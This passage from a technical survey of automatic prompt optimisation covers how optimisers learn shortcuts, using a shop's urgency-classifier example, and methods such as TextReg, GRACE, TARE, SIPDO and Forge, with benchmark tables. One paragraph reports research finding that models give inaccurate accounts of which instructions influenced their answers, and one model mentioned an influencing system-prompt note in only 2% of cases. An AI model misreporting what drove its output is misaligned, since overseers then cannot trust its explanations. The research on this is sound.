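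A prompt's edit history can also help reveal a shortcut. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) traces an optimiser that revises prompts after reflecting on errors. Its first revision mostly added general guidance and improved the score. Later revisions added narrow logic and phrasing tied to particular examples.

Software can search an optimised prompt for text copied from the benchmark's data. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in both. Sixteen of 19 prompts had none, and the other three shared only a stock mathematical phrase or a true/false answer template. This method can't detect paraphrases.

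A language model can turn a long prompt into a list of rules for a person to review. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts such rules and writes test inputs for them. A model then checks whether the outputs comply with the prompt, but not whether they are correct. From the shop's prompt, the tool would extract the rule that any message with an order number must be labelled "urgent", and a target model that followed this rule would pass. If the shop generated the tests from its own definition of urgency, the prompt could fail them.

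A prominent instruction may have no effect, and reading the prompt is not enough to find this out. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. The prompt also told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested, but the model gave the correct answer, one hour, in all five samples. When asked which part of the prompt would change its answer most if removed, the model chose the instruction to give a smaller number. Removing that instruction did not change the answer, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60.

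Six leading models averaged about 81% on three-option questions of this kind. Zeng and colleagues warn that always giving the same answer can also score well on some of their tasks. They found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own behaviour than at predicting another model's, so the target model is not necessarily the best one to ask.

Models can also fail to report an instruction that does affect them. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a note in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) gave a wrong answer to the user's question. With this note, Qwen3-8B answered correctly only 5% of the time. After it was trained to report what influenced its answers, it mentioned such notes in only 2% of the cases where they had affected its answer.

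Ratings of a prompt's general qualities also need checking. Gong and Wen compared GPT-4o's ratings with simple text statistics, such as word counts. They found only seven of the 19 expected correlations, even though they counted any correlation stronger than 0.1.

Asking a model why a prompt lost accuracy can be misleading because the question, like ProTeGi's request for criticism, presupposes that the prompt is at fault. Suppose the starting prompt averages 96.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, and an optimised prompt scores 96.5%. The 0.4-point drop is smaller than one standard deviation and, on 200 questions, less than one answer. A model given both scores and a wrong answer may still attribute the drop to "over-specification", since almost any detailed instruction fits that description.

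The shop could check how reliable such a diagnosis is by hiding the scores from the model and mixing in prompts that lost no accuracy. If the model reports faults in those prompts about as often as in the others, its explanations are little evidence of the cause. When it names a particular instruction, a removal test can show whether that instruction made a difference.

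## Penalising length and narrow rules during the search

Several optimisers include steps to keep narrow rules out of the prompt during the search. They filter the criticism, request simpler text, reject edits that don't help, or favour prompts that still work when reworded. Learning theory partly supports this, since a shorter prompt has a tighter limit on its generalisation gap. But the order-number shortcut is short and applies to every message, so penalising length or narrowness does little to remove it.

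### A measure of narrowness

*TextReg* contains the most explicit account of what such a penalty should measure. It treats a prompt as a set of rules. The *scope* of a rule is the average degree to which the rule is relevant to an input, from 0 to 1. The average covers all inputs that pose the same task, including ones that differ in wording, size or difficulty from the training examples. For a task of counting objects, the paper's example of a broad rule tells the model to go through the items individually before it gives a total. Its example of a narrow rule is:

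> When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits.

The *representational inefficiency* of a prompt p combines its length with the narrowness of its rules:

inefficiency(p) = (number of tokens in p) × (1 − average scope of its rules)

An ideal search would then look for the prompt with the lowest value of

L_train(p) + λ × inefficiency(p)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

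Suppose each of the two rules takes 15 tokens, the first is relevant to every question, and 2% of questions mention tomatoes. The first rule alone has an inefficiency of 15 × (1 − 1) = 0. Adding the tomato rule lowers the average scope to 0.51 and raises the inefficiency to 30 × 0.49 = 14.7. With ten such patches, the inefficiency is 147. A prompt whose rules are all relevant to every input has an inefficiency of zero, however long it is.

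TextReg never computes this measure. The program counts tokens exactly, but it has no numerical estimate of scope and no value for λ. A language model judges whether a correction is narrow and whether an edit has made the prompt narrower.

### TextReg's three stages

TextReg builds on TextGrad, the textual-gradient method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, and adds three stages to each step:

1. **Filtering the feedback.** A model receives a criticism, the current prompt, and the input and output that led to the criticism. It classifies the proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style. It rewrites general rules without names or specific numbers and discards the rest. It also sees a list, called RuleBank, of rules accepted earlier and how often each has come up. A correction that keeps coming back is more likely to pass.
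2. **Checking the edit.** The program compares the current prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, the next rewrite should compress it. A model also lists the rules that changed and judges whether the prompt has become narrower. It treats each new rule as a patch unless there is clear evidence that it is general. If the prompt has become narrower, the next rewrite should broaden or remove the patches. Another request turns these aims into advice about particular sentences.
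3. **Guiding the rewrite.** The optimiser model receives the filtered criticism and the advice together. If they conflict, it looks for an edit that satisfies both. If there is none, the correction to the task takes priority.

In the shop example, the first stage would probably discard "If a heater is smoking, the message is urgent". The criticism that led to the order-number rule would probably pass. It mentions no particular order, seems to apply to many messages, and would recur in later batches because the forms keep producing the same pattern. Each recurrence would raise its count in RuleBank.

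The filter might then discard the later exceptions for invoices, cleaning questions and reviews, which correct some of the shortcut's mistakes. If the filter kept them, a model asked in the second stage to replace the three exceptions with a broader principle might write "unless the matter can wait", which would bring the prompt closer to the intended rule.

### Tests on harder puzzles

*TextReg* optimised prompts for working out the order of three objects from clues, tracking three objects through a series of swaps, and solving the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It then tested the prompts on versions of the two puzzles with five and seven objects, and on two other arithmetic collections, SVAMP and MultiArith.

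Each search used 36 training examples, with Qwen2.5-7B as the target model and GPT-4o as the optimiser model. The tests used four other open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy over these four models, and the figures for optimisers are also averaged over four searches. REVOLVE is related to TextGrad but also takes into account how the target model's answers change between rounds.

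| Prompt | Order, 5 objects | Order, 7 objects | Swaps, 5 objects | Swaps, 7 objects | SVAMP | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step prompt | 55.2% | 49.3% | 56.5% | 52.0% | 87.4% | 95.6% |
| TextGrad | 49.8% | 46.1% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 93.3% |
| REVOLVE | 51.8% | 46.4% | 62.3% | 58.8% | 86.2% | 95.3% |
| TextReg | 56.9% | 51.5% | 68.4% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 95.7% |

TextReg's largest lead over TextGrad was 11.8 points, with Phi-3.5-mini on the five-object ordering puzzles. Most of that lead arose because TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain prompt. The plain prompt scored 57.0%, TextGrad's prompts 46.1% and TextReg's 57.9%. TextGrad's prompts scored below the plain prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and test set. With Phi-3.5-mini, REVOLVE's prompts scored below it on all six test sets.

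TextReg's own prompts scored below the plain prompt in two combinations of model and dataset, both with Phi-3.5-mini. They scored 88.5% against 90.4% on SVAMP, and 94.7% against 97.0% on MultiArith. On average, TextReg gained about 12 points over the plain prompt on the swap puzzles, about 2 on the ordering puzzles and almost none on arithmetic.

A stricter rule for accepting edits would have been enough for the arithmetic problems, where leaving the starting prompt almost unchanged worked at least as well as twelve steps of optimisation. In the main experiment, the team accepted an edit on GSM8K if validation accuracy fell by no more than one point. In a separate run that allowed no fall, each method accepted at most three of its twelve edits. In that run, TextGrad averaged 86.8% on SVAMP and 96.4% on MultiArith, about 2 and 3 points higher than in the main experiment, and TextReg averaged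 87.2% and 97.1%.

### How much of the lead comes from the penalty

TextReg made 174 calls to the optimiser model in each search, while TextGrad made 84. To check whether the extra calls explained the lead, the team gave TextGrad eight candidate rewrites per step and one more call to choose the one that best addressed the criticism. They also tested TextGrad with a plain penalty on length:

| Method | Order, 5 objects | Order, 7 objects | Swaps, 5 objects | Swaps, 7 objects |
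|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 49.8% | 46.1% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 54.8% | 48.5% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| TextGrad with 180 calls | 54.9% | 50.1% | 63.0% | 63.6% |
| TextReg | 56.9% | 51.5% | 68.4% | 64.1% |

With a similar number of calls, TextGrad came within 2 points of TextReg on three of the four tests. On the fourth, the five-object swap puzzles, TextReg led by 5.4 points, which is the best evidence in this comparison that the penalty itself helps. The length penalty alone helped mainly with the ordering puzzles.

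TextReg's lead over TextGrad also came partly from the change of model between search and test. On seven-object swap puzzles with Llama-3-8B, TextReg led by 10.3 points when both methods had optimised their prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, but by 3.2 points when the search itself used Llama-3-8B. Some of TextGrad's loss in the main experiment therefore probably came from instructions that suited Qwen, rather than from a narrow rule about three objects.

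When Qwen2.5-7B answered new three-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts scored slightly higher than TextReg's, with 92.2% against 91.5% on ordering and 89.8% against 86.0% on swaps. TextGrad's prompts would therefore have looked better on an ordinary test set, even though they did worse on larger puzzles.

Removing any of the three stages lowered average accuracy on the larger puzzles for all four test models. Without the second stage, which checks edits, accuracy on the original kinds of task rose from 88.8% to 90.1%, so the checks seem to improve transfer but reduce fit to the source tasks. Without the first stage, which filters the criticism, accuracy on the original kinds of task fell to 85.8%, so the filter seems to remove some bad advice as well as narrow advice.

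These tests don't show whether TextReg would help a current frontier model. GPT-4o, which wrote the prompts, dates from 2024, and a newer optimiser model might write fewer narrow patches. A stronger target model might be better at ignoring rules that don't apply. With Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, TextReg's lead over TextGrad was only 1.0 to 2.2 points, partly because both methods scored at least 95% on the swap puzzles. Long instruction files for AI agents give patches more room to build up, but the team did not test those.

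### Cleaning up the criticism

*Rethinking Prompt Optimization* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) introduces BReAD, a method that refines the criticism before it is used to rewrite the prompt. BReAD combines notes on which instructions already work with *feedback diversification*, in which the optimiser model comments several times on the same batch of answers and a further call summarises the points that recur. This assumes that a one-off complaint is more likely to be noise.

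They tested the summaries separately by adding them to an existing optimiser, PromptAgent, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the target model. Over five runs per task, summaries of six comments raised average accuracy on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 5.7 points, and results varied less between runs. The smallest gain, on the penguin questions, was not statistically significant.

The benefit peaked at about six comments. With eight to ten, the summaries became too general to contain usable advice, and accuracy fell. Pushing too hard for generality during a search can therefore remove useful detail.

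Agreement among the comments is also weak evidence about the task, because they all concern the same examples. If the shop's optimiser model saw the insulin, repeated-charge and old-flat messages six times, it could mention order numbers in all six comments, and a coincidence would then appear in the summary as a consistent finding.

*TextResNet* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with chains of model calls, where a prompt can be blamed for another component's mistake. For example, if a search step returns the wrong documents, criticism of the final answer may add an unnecessary rule to the answering prompt. TextResNet uses a model to judge whether each fault is local or comes from an earlier step, then sends the criticism to the component responsible. In a test where the team shuffled the first component's output among different questions, the last component's feedback correctly traced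 the fault to its input 96% of the time.

TextResNet also puts a direct warning in its request to the optimiser model:

> DO NOT mention specific entities, code variables, or exact answers from the feedback.

The request gives the example that "Handle uninitialized variables" is better than "Handle variable x". This would discourage the sentence about the smoking heater but allow "contains an order number", which mentions no specific order.

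There is no evidence on how much the warning contributes. TextResNet scored 46.2 on HotpotQA, compared with 24.9 for TextGrad, but the ablation covers only four larger changes, such as the routing of criticism and the choice of which component to optimise next. Testing the warning would require running the complete system with and without it.

### Asking for simpler text

*DLPO* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) controls the prompt's wording by adding two standing instructions to the optimiser model's request. One asks it to simplify long, complex sentences. The other asks it to delete any sentence that it is certain has no effect or does harm, and to keep the rest. Peng and colleagues compare these to L2 and L1 regularisation, two penalties that keep a model's weights small or set many of them to zero. In *DLPO*, the optimiser model decides what to simplify or delete without a numerical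 penalty.

The experiment tested the two instructions by optimising prompts for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, with six runs in each condition. BigGSM contains longer school mathematics problems, and MATH contains more advanced ones.

| Test set | Without the two instructions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| BigGSM | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| Object counting | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| MATH | 67.9% | 70.5% |

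The gain of 6.2 points on object counting is similar in size to its standard error, which is about 5 to 8 points. This estimate assumes six runs per condition and the standard deviations of 9 to 14 points between runs seen on that task in comparable searches with 50 training examples. Doubling the training set from 50 to 100 examples had a similar effect, raising average accuracy by 5.3 points on object counting, 4.3 on BigGSM and 4.1 on MATH, although the team ran each size only three times.

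The complete method encourages bold changes early in the search and only limits the number of sentence changes near the end, whereas SkillOpt caps its edits at every step. Despite the requests for simplicity, one of the finished prompts for BigGSM has ten numbered pieces of advice. One is to refine responses continuously through feedback. This is broad and easy to read, but it is hard to see how it could help a model that answers a single question and receives no feedback.

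In the *TextReg* team's comparison, DLPO nearly matched TextReg on the five-object swap puzzles, scoring 67.9% against 68.4%, and was about 2 to 4 points behind on the other three puzzle tests. Two fixed sentences may provide some of the benefit of a more elaborate system, although DLPO's other techniques also contributed to its scores.

### Compressing only when progress stops

GRACE, the method in *No Loss, No Gain*, lets a prompt grow while updates keep improving it. Each update uses three examples that the target model got right and three that it got wrong. The optimiser model has to fix the errors while keeping what works, and the new prompt replaces the old one only if it scores higher in validation. After five rejections in a row, GRACE compresses the prompt by merging repeated points and turning case-specific instructions into general ones. The search then continues from the compressed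 prompt, even if it scores lower.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the target model, GRACE matched or beat four other optimisers on all 11 tasks. It averaged 94.1% on the five reasoning tasks, compared with 89.4% for the next best optimiser. It generated at most 80 prompts per task, while most other methods generated about 300. Every method's scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team tested several prompts that had done well in validation and reported the best test result.

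The ablation used a single task, TREC question classification:

- With only one correct answer among the six examples, accuracy improved early and then stalled. With five, progress was steadier but slow.
- When GRACE accepted every update, it quickly got stuck at a lower level of accuracy.
- Without compression, most of the improvement came early, and accuracy then fluctuated.

This is moderate evidence that the parts work together on TREC. It doesn't show how much each contributes on other tasks.

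The same experiment shows why prompt length is a poor measure of quality. Accuracy often peaked when the prompt was longest, just before compression, but at several compression points it stayed level or rose as the prompt got shorter. The added text seems to have included both useful instructions and unnecessary text, and counting tokens doesn't distinguish them.

Compression has an advantage over TextReg's early filter because it works on several patches at once. A single exception for invoices looks like a special case, but a group of three exceptions may reveal that nothing bad happens in any of them if the customer waits. The validation gate still depends on the available examples, however. If they come from the shop's forms, then even after compression the gate will reject any change towards the intended rule that lowers the score.

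### Preferring prompts that survive rewording

Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, address a different weakness. A prompt may score well only in one exact wording and lose accuracy when someone replaces "count" with "tally". Their method, TARE, judges a prompt by its worst paraphrase:

worst-case loss(p) = the highest loss among p and its paraphrases

In practice, TARE can test only a few paraphrases. It finds the one that produces the most errors on a small batch, and the optimiser model uses those errors to revise the original prompt. TARE then paraphrases each revision and keeps the revision whose worst paraphrase does best. It accepts that revision only if the worst case also improves in validation. A variant, ATARE, learns which parts of the prompt are sensitive to rewording and changes them less.

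Across four reasoning tasks, five target models and two optimiser models, TARE scored between 0 and 10 points higher than TextGrad. In an ablation with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell when the team removed the search for bad paraphrases, the revision method that uses them, or the validation check. The main results give the accuracy of the finished prompts, so they do not directly show how much rewording the prompts lowers accuracy.

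Robustness to wording could help against selection luck when a prompt leads because of one lucky phrase, but it is unrelated to a rule's scope. The order-number shortcut could be reworded as "Treat any message with an order reference as urgent" and would score about as well on the forms. The heater patch would survive rewording too.

### When the longer or narrower rule is correct

The main objection to all these controls is that a task may need a long prompt or a specialised rule. If the answer key for a set of counting questions treats tomatoes as vegetables, the tomato rule is correct. The advice to list each item can't replace it, because a model could list every item and still put tomatoes in the wrong group. The shop's convention that gift-card questions are urgent is a similar case.

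TextReg's formula shows how a penalty can remove such a rule. In the counting example, the tomato rule added 14.7 to the inefficiency, and it can correct at most 2% of answers. If λ is greater than 0.02/14.7, or about 0.0014, the ideal search will drop the rule even if it corrects the answer to every question about tomatoes. For a rule of the same length that matters in one question in a thousand, the threshold for λ is about twenty times lower.

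Rare cases can also matter more than their frequency suggests. A message about a smoking heater may arrive once in several months, but missing it could lead to a fire. Scope measures how often a rule is relevant, not how much harm a mistake would do. The shop could allow for this by giving dangerous mistakes more weight in the loss, or by keeping safety rules in a part of the prompt that the optimiser cannot edit.

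The *TextReg* paper accepts that a useful instruction may be long or specialised, and its third stage gives the correction priority over the penalty. But this protects only corrections that get past the first stage, where the filter is supposed to discard narrow patches that RuleBank doesn't support. A rare but correct rule has few chances to gain that support. With 36 training examples, a case that makes up 2% of inputs has about a 48% chance of not appearing and about a 35% chance of appearing exactly once.

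A short, general rule can be just as misleading. Both the order-number shortcut and the intended rule apply to every message, so both have an inefficiency of zero under TextReg's formula. If the search breaks ties by length, it will choose the shortcut. *TextReg*'s tests on five- and seven-object puzzles can expose instructions that work only for three objects, but they would not expose a false cue that also appears in the larger puzzles.

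The evidence on length is mixed even without shortcuts. In the *TextReg* experiments, TextGrad's prompts for the ordering and swap puzzles grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and their accuracy on seven-object puzzles with two of the models fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's final prompts were longer than REVOLVE's (160 tokens against 131) but more accurate (47.0% against 43.9%). Lumer and colleagues' research agent also did better on new topics after optimisation, although its prompts had become much longer.

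A designer could replace some of the guesswork by estimating directly how often a rule applies. In the shop example, staff could count how many of 200 unlabelled messages a suspicious rule applies to. A low count would mean the rule is narrow. To see whether the rule helps, they could test the prompt with and without it on labelled messages to which it applies. *TextReg* does not check its model's judgements against such a count.

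For the order-number rule, the count would be 200 out of 200, and the results of a removal test on messages from the forms would support keeping it. The shop needs messages for which the rule gives the wrong label.

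## Choosing and making examples that expose a shortcut

The shop's staff could write such messages in a few minutes. Suppose they add two to the original eight:

| | Message | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Order 40795 arrived today. Do you make the same lamp in green? | not urgent |
| 10 | My parcel has my passport in it and I fly tomorrow, but I can't find the order number. | urgent |

These are *disagreement examples*, on which the intended rule and the shortcut give different labels. Message 9 alone breaks the tie, because the intended rule now gets nine out of nine and the shortcut eight. But the optimiser model can repair the shortcut with an exception for customers who ask about another product. Message 10 goes against the rule in the other direction, so that exception doesn't help with it:

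| Rule | Messages 1–8 | Messages 1–9 | Messages 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Order number | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Order number, except for product questions | 8 | 9 | 9 |

A second exception would restore the tie, so the shop needs several disagreement examples that differ from one another.

Any ninth message would rule out about half of the accidental rules counted earlier, but a random message from the forms has only a 2% chance of contradicting the order-number rule. The shop would need to label about 150 form messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one exception.

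Disagreement examples also change which prompt scores highest. On 200 validation messages from the forms, the shortcut should get about 196 right and the intended rule 190. Another 200 form messages would double the shortcut's lead. Seven disagreement examples would be just enough to reverse it, since the intended rule should get 95% of them right and the shortcut none. They have to be in the validation set as well as the training set, or the search may generate the better prompt and then discard it. The combined score no longer estimates accuracy on form messages, so the shop should record scores for the two groups separately and hold back some of the new messages for the final reversed-cue test.

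### More examples of the same kind

Enlarging the training set may not help much on its own. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, optimised prompts for GPT-4o-mini with 100, 200 and 300 examples on six datasets covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and fact checking. They used half of the examples to find mistakes and half to choose among the rewritten prompts. Average test accuracy was 74.1%, 74.3% and 74.0% respectively, compared with 74.5% for the starting prompts. Each average comes from 1,200 answers, so a difference of half a point is only six answers.

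The extra examples did contain usable information, because accuracy rose from 75.8% with a pool of 100 to 78.3% with a pool of 300 when the team instead put the five most similar examples into the prompt for each question. The optimiser ran for only three rounds, and GPT-4o-mini both wrote the new prompts and followed them, so a stronger optimiser model might have made better use of the data. Peng and colleagues did see gains when they doubled a smaller training set. Neither team chose its additional examples to contradict a rule the search had already found.

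### Unlabelled examples from the new source

If the chat window is already open, the shop has real messages from it but no labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this problem in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*. They call the labelled data the *source group* and the data that comes later the *target group*. Using APE and GPT-3.5, they optimised a prompt on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task. The switch made little difference between datasets for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It lowered the score by more than 8 points between some datasets within each of three other tasks, which were customer reviews, common-sense questions and reading comprehension.

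A prompt optimised on another group sometimes scored higher than one optimised on the target. On SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, a prompt optimised on the science questions in OpenbookQA scored 79.9%, while one optimised on SocialIQA scored 75.6%. OpenbookQA's questions had the most varied vocabulary of the three common-sense datasets, which Li and colleagues think partly explains the result.

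Their method, Generalized Prompt Optimization (GPO), uses the target inputs in three steps:

1. A language model writes several prompts, each from a different part of the labelled source group.
2. Each prompt labels every target input. GPO takes the most common label and keeps the example only if enough of the prompts agree.
3. GPO mixes the newly labelled examples with the source examples in equal numbers and runs APE on the mixture.

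The table shows performance on three target groups. The first two rows give accuracy and the third gives word overlap (F1). "Inputs only" means APE saw the target inputs without labels.

| Source → target | Handwritten | APE on source | Inputs only | GPO | APE with true target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews → Flipkart reviews | 80.0 | 78.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| SocialIQA → OpenbookQA | 60.0 | 71.2 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
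| Numerical answers → text answers | 37.1 | 20.1 | 16.1 | 27.7 | 63.1 |

On the first two targets, most of GPO's gain came from using the target inputs, and the labels added little. The labels helped more on Flipkart when each answer was decided by majority vote across all the prompts' outputs, where GPO scored 84.5% and the version without labels scored 80.7%. Performance on the source groups barely changed, with a loss of 0.6 points on Yelp and small gains on the other two. The main drawback is the extra labelling runs, since every prompt must process every target input.

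In the third row, where the labels were bad, GPO's prompt did worse than the handwritten one. Only 3.7% of its labels for the text answers were correct. Requiring agreement raised label accuracy from 82% to 94% on Flipkart and from 70% to 84% on OpenbookQA, but by only 0.1 points in this case.

Agreement is also a poor guide when the prompts share a shortcut. If all of them come from the shop's forms and contain the order-number rule, they will all label "Someone is in my account and buying things with my card" as not urgent. If six out of ten contain the intended rule and four the shortcut, they will split on that message, and an 80% agreement threshold would discard it. The shop would do better to send disagreement examples like this one to its staff.

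### What followed

Later work tried to do without the target inputs. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, looks for the prompt with the best worst-case score:

choose p to maximise the lowest expected score of p over all distributions Q close to D

In the experiments, the method changes the weights of two tasks at a time, within a fixed limit, to find the least favourable mixture. Average accuracy over 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%, with 18 gains, 8 ties and 6 losses. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 25 to 30 points for rewriting text in a formal style, but its results section reports only 5 points, from 63% to 68%, which is the safer figure to use.

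Changing the weights of examples helps only if the data already contain a counterexample to the shortcut. The shortcut makes no errors on the shop's first eight messages, so its error is zero under any weighting. Once message 9 is added, the shortcut's error is 11% with equal weights and rises to 25% if message 9 gets a quarter of the total weight.

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) places both methods in a small body of work on robust prompts, within a literature that usually assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. *TextReg* is also part of this work, but it changes how the optimiser edits the prompt and leaves the data unchanged.

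### Generating harder examples

A language model can also write new examples. In the method of Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SIPDO*, generation and prompt repair alternate:

1. The generator draws a label and writes a question to match it, at a set level of difficulty.
2. The target model answers the question under the current prompt. If the answer is wrong, the optimiser model explains the failure and edits the prompt.
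3. The system tests the edited prompt on the current errors and repeats the repair until they are gone.
4. It then tests the prompt on every question generated so far. Any new error goes back for repair.
5. When the prompt passes, the generator writes a harder question. There are usually 10 levels, and 25 for two of the tasks.

On six reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, SIPDO averaged 89.1% and PromptAgent, an optimiser that uses a fixed dataset, averaged 89.2%. With GPT-4o-mini, SIPDO averaged 87.3% and PromptAgent averaged 85.2%.

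Without the rising difficulty, SIPDO's average fell to 73.7% with GPT-4o and 66.1% with GPT-4o-mini. On object counting, GPT-4o dropped from 91.1% to 53.8%. The easy questions had therefore led to a prompt that was worse than a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, which scored 85.2%. Yu and colleagues also tried asking for the most unusual examples possible, without raising the difficulty gradually. This brought no measurable gain, because the target model either solved the questions at once or received slight variations on old ones.

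A shortcut can still give the right label on a harder example. For one task, the paper prints the request sent to the generator. It contains two real examples, the earlier generated ones and an instruction to follow the logic of the examples, but not the current prompt or its mistakes. Given two of the shop's messages and the label "urgent", a model would probably write a complicated emergency that still mentions an order number, so the shortcut would give the right label at every level of difficulty.

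### Building examples around a failure

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) presents Forge, a system that starts from the mistakes. Its prompt search resembles GEPA's. Alongside this search, a model sorts the failures into a *failure memory*. Each entry describes a general mechanism without the names and details of individual cases, and the original failures are attached as evidence.

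Two failures in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated phone apps, show how this works. One agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers. It followed five but missed a sixth, who was on a later page of results. Another agent had to accept ten payment requests but accepted only two, also because it had read an incomplete list. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search". A rule about classical artists would have fixed only the first.

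When the best validation score stops rising for a set number of steps, usually 15, Forge generates new training examples of four kinds. In one case the target model had answered "Michael J. Fox" where the benchmark's answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". From this failure Forge produced:

| Kind | Question asks for | Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The full biographical name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black* | Willard Carroll Smith II | The correction should apply to a new case |
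| Negative | The professional name of an Oscars host born Caryn Elaine Johnson | Whoopi Goldberg | The correction should not apply |
| Boundary | The professional name of the actor in the original question | Michael J. Fox | One changed condition reverses the answer |
| Stress | The full name of the writer of "Manic Monday", among articles on other people called Prince | Prince Rogers Nelson | The correction should survive distractions |

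The negative and boundary questions are disagreement examples for the hasty rule "always give the full birth name". But the generated questions specify which name to give, while the original question, as Yuan and Qian describe it, did not. A prompt that tells the model to give the requested name might still fail on the original question, whose expected answer looks like a quirk of the benchmark.

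With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the target model, Forge averaged 72.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for GEPA and 55.7% for the starting prompts. Yuan and Qian added the parts of Forge one at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt search alone | 64.2% |
| With examples generated from random training items | 62.4% |
| With failure memory | 68.2% |
| With the four kinds of example | 72.2% |

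Generating more data helped only when the data targeted failures. The last step supports varying the examples in several directions, but it doesn't separate the effect of the negative and boundary questions from that of the other two kinds. When Yuan and Qian gave Forge's examples to three other optimisers on three benchmarks, all nine scores rose, by 2 to 9 points. Most of the test sets had only 100 questions and the comparison used one seed, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single gain. The tests came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so they could not rule out shortcuts.

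Forge needs a failure before it can produce new cases. The order-number prompt makes no mistakes on the shop's first eight messages, so the memory has no entry about order numbers. Once the prompt fails on message 9, Forge could produce many similar cases.

### Who checks the generated labels

A wrong label on a generated example can teach the wrong rule. SIPDO mainly guards against this by choosing the label first and then asking for a question that fits it, but the question may still not fit. For the MMLU exam questions, three model-based reviewers also all had to approve each item. For geometric shapes, a program read the drawing commands and rejected any item whose shape did not match its label.

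In Forge, a verifier judges separately whether an example is correct and whether it tests the intended failure. On four benchmarks, Forge accepted 234 of 270 attempts. Of the other 36, 11 were malformed and the verifier rejected 25, 18 of which had faults such as a wrong answer or missing evidence. The acceptance rate does not measure how many accepted examples have wrong labels, and Yuan and Qian report no human audit of the accepted answers. To check for leaks, they used GPT-5.5 to compare every generated example with the validation and test questions, and manually checked a random tenth. Neither check found a match.

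In both systems, different steps may share the same blind spots because they often use the same model. In most of SIPDO's experiments, a single model wrote the data and repaired the prompt. In Forge, GPT-5.5 analysed the failures, rewrote the prompts, generated the examples and verified them. Replacing it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed scores by an average of 1.7 points on six benchmarks, but this doesn't test the effect of using different models to generate and verify examples.

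The risk depends on what else the check uses. For HotPotQA, Forge's generator and verifier could both search Wikipedia, and SIPDO's shape program doesn't rely on a model's judgement at all. The shop has neither kind of evidence. A model that treats order numbers as a sign of urgency could write a chat message, label it by that rule and approve the label. The staff would have to check the labels, at least for messages where the cue and the apparent urgency conflict.

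### Balancing the groups

Existing data can also supply disagreement examples, depending on how the designer splits them. A *stratified split* keeps each category in the same proportion in the training, validation and test sets. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) used one to optimise prompts for writing formal specifications, which are machine-checkable descriptions of what a program should do. They stratified 662 Java methods by control-flow structure, such as branches and loops, and used 101 for training, 50 for validation and 511 for testing. They did this to prevent GEPA from overfitting to a few patterns.

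The results were modest. When optimisation started from a plain instruction, the share of specifications that passed the verifier rose from 17.8% to 18.6% on the test split and from 39.8% to 46.6% on a second benchmark. When it started from a prompt with worked examples, the share rose from 19.2% to 19.8% on the test split but fell from 46.6% to 44.1% on the second benchmark. Each of these last two changes is a difference of three tasks. Misu and colleagues did not run GEPA with an unstratified split, so the experiment does not show how much stratification contributed.

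A proportional split also preserves a shortcut. If the shop stratifies by label, each set will contain the same 2% of exceptions as the forms. To bring the shortcut's score down to 50%, the shop would need to sort messages by both label and order number, then take equal numbers from each of the four groups. There would be about 20 exceptions in 1,000 form messages, but someone would have to suspect the order number before the shop could sort by it.

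### Two well-chosen questions

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that a search can do better with two questions than with thirty. They trained a model by reinforcement learning to write prompts, and asked why this worked on some tasks and not on others. Suppose N prompts each produce M answers to one question, and let pₙ be the chance of a correct answer under prompt n, with p̄ the average of these chances. The expected variance of the measured scores is

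(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise, because the model's answers vary even with the same prompt. The second comes from real differences between prompts, and the search can learn only from these.

Averaging over more questions reduces noise, but it can also hide differences between prompts. If prompt A solves one question 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and prompt B does the reverse, the prompts differ by 60 points on each question but tie at an average of 50%. This cancellation was severe on the AIME mathematics competition and much weaker on instructions with precise constraints.

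The p1 method estimates the second term for every possible pair of training questions and keeps the pair with the largest value. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B after training on questions from AIME 2024:

| Training questions | Gain in training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| All 30 | 0 points | 47.2% | 54.6% |
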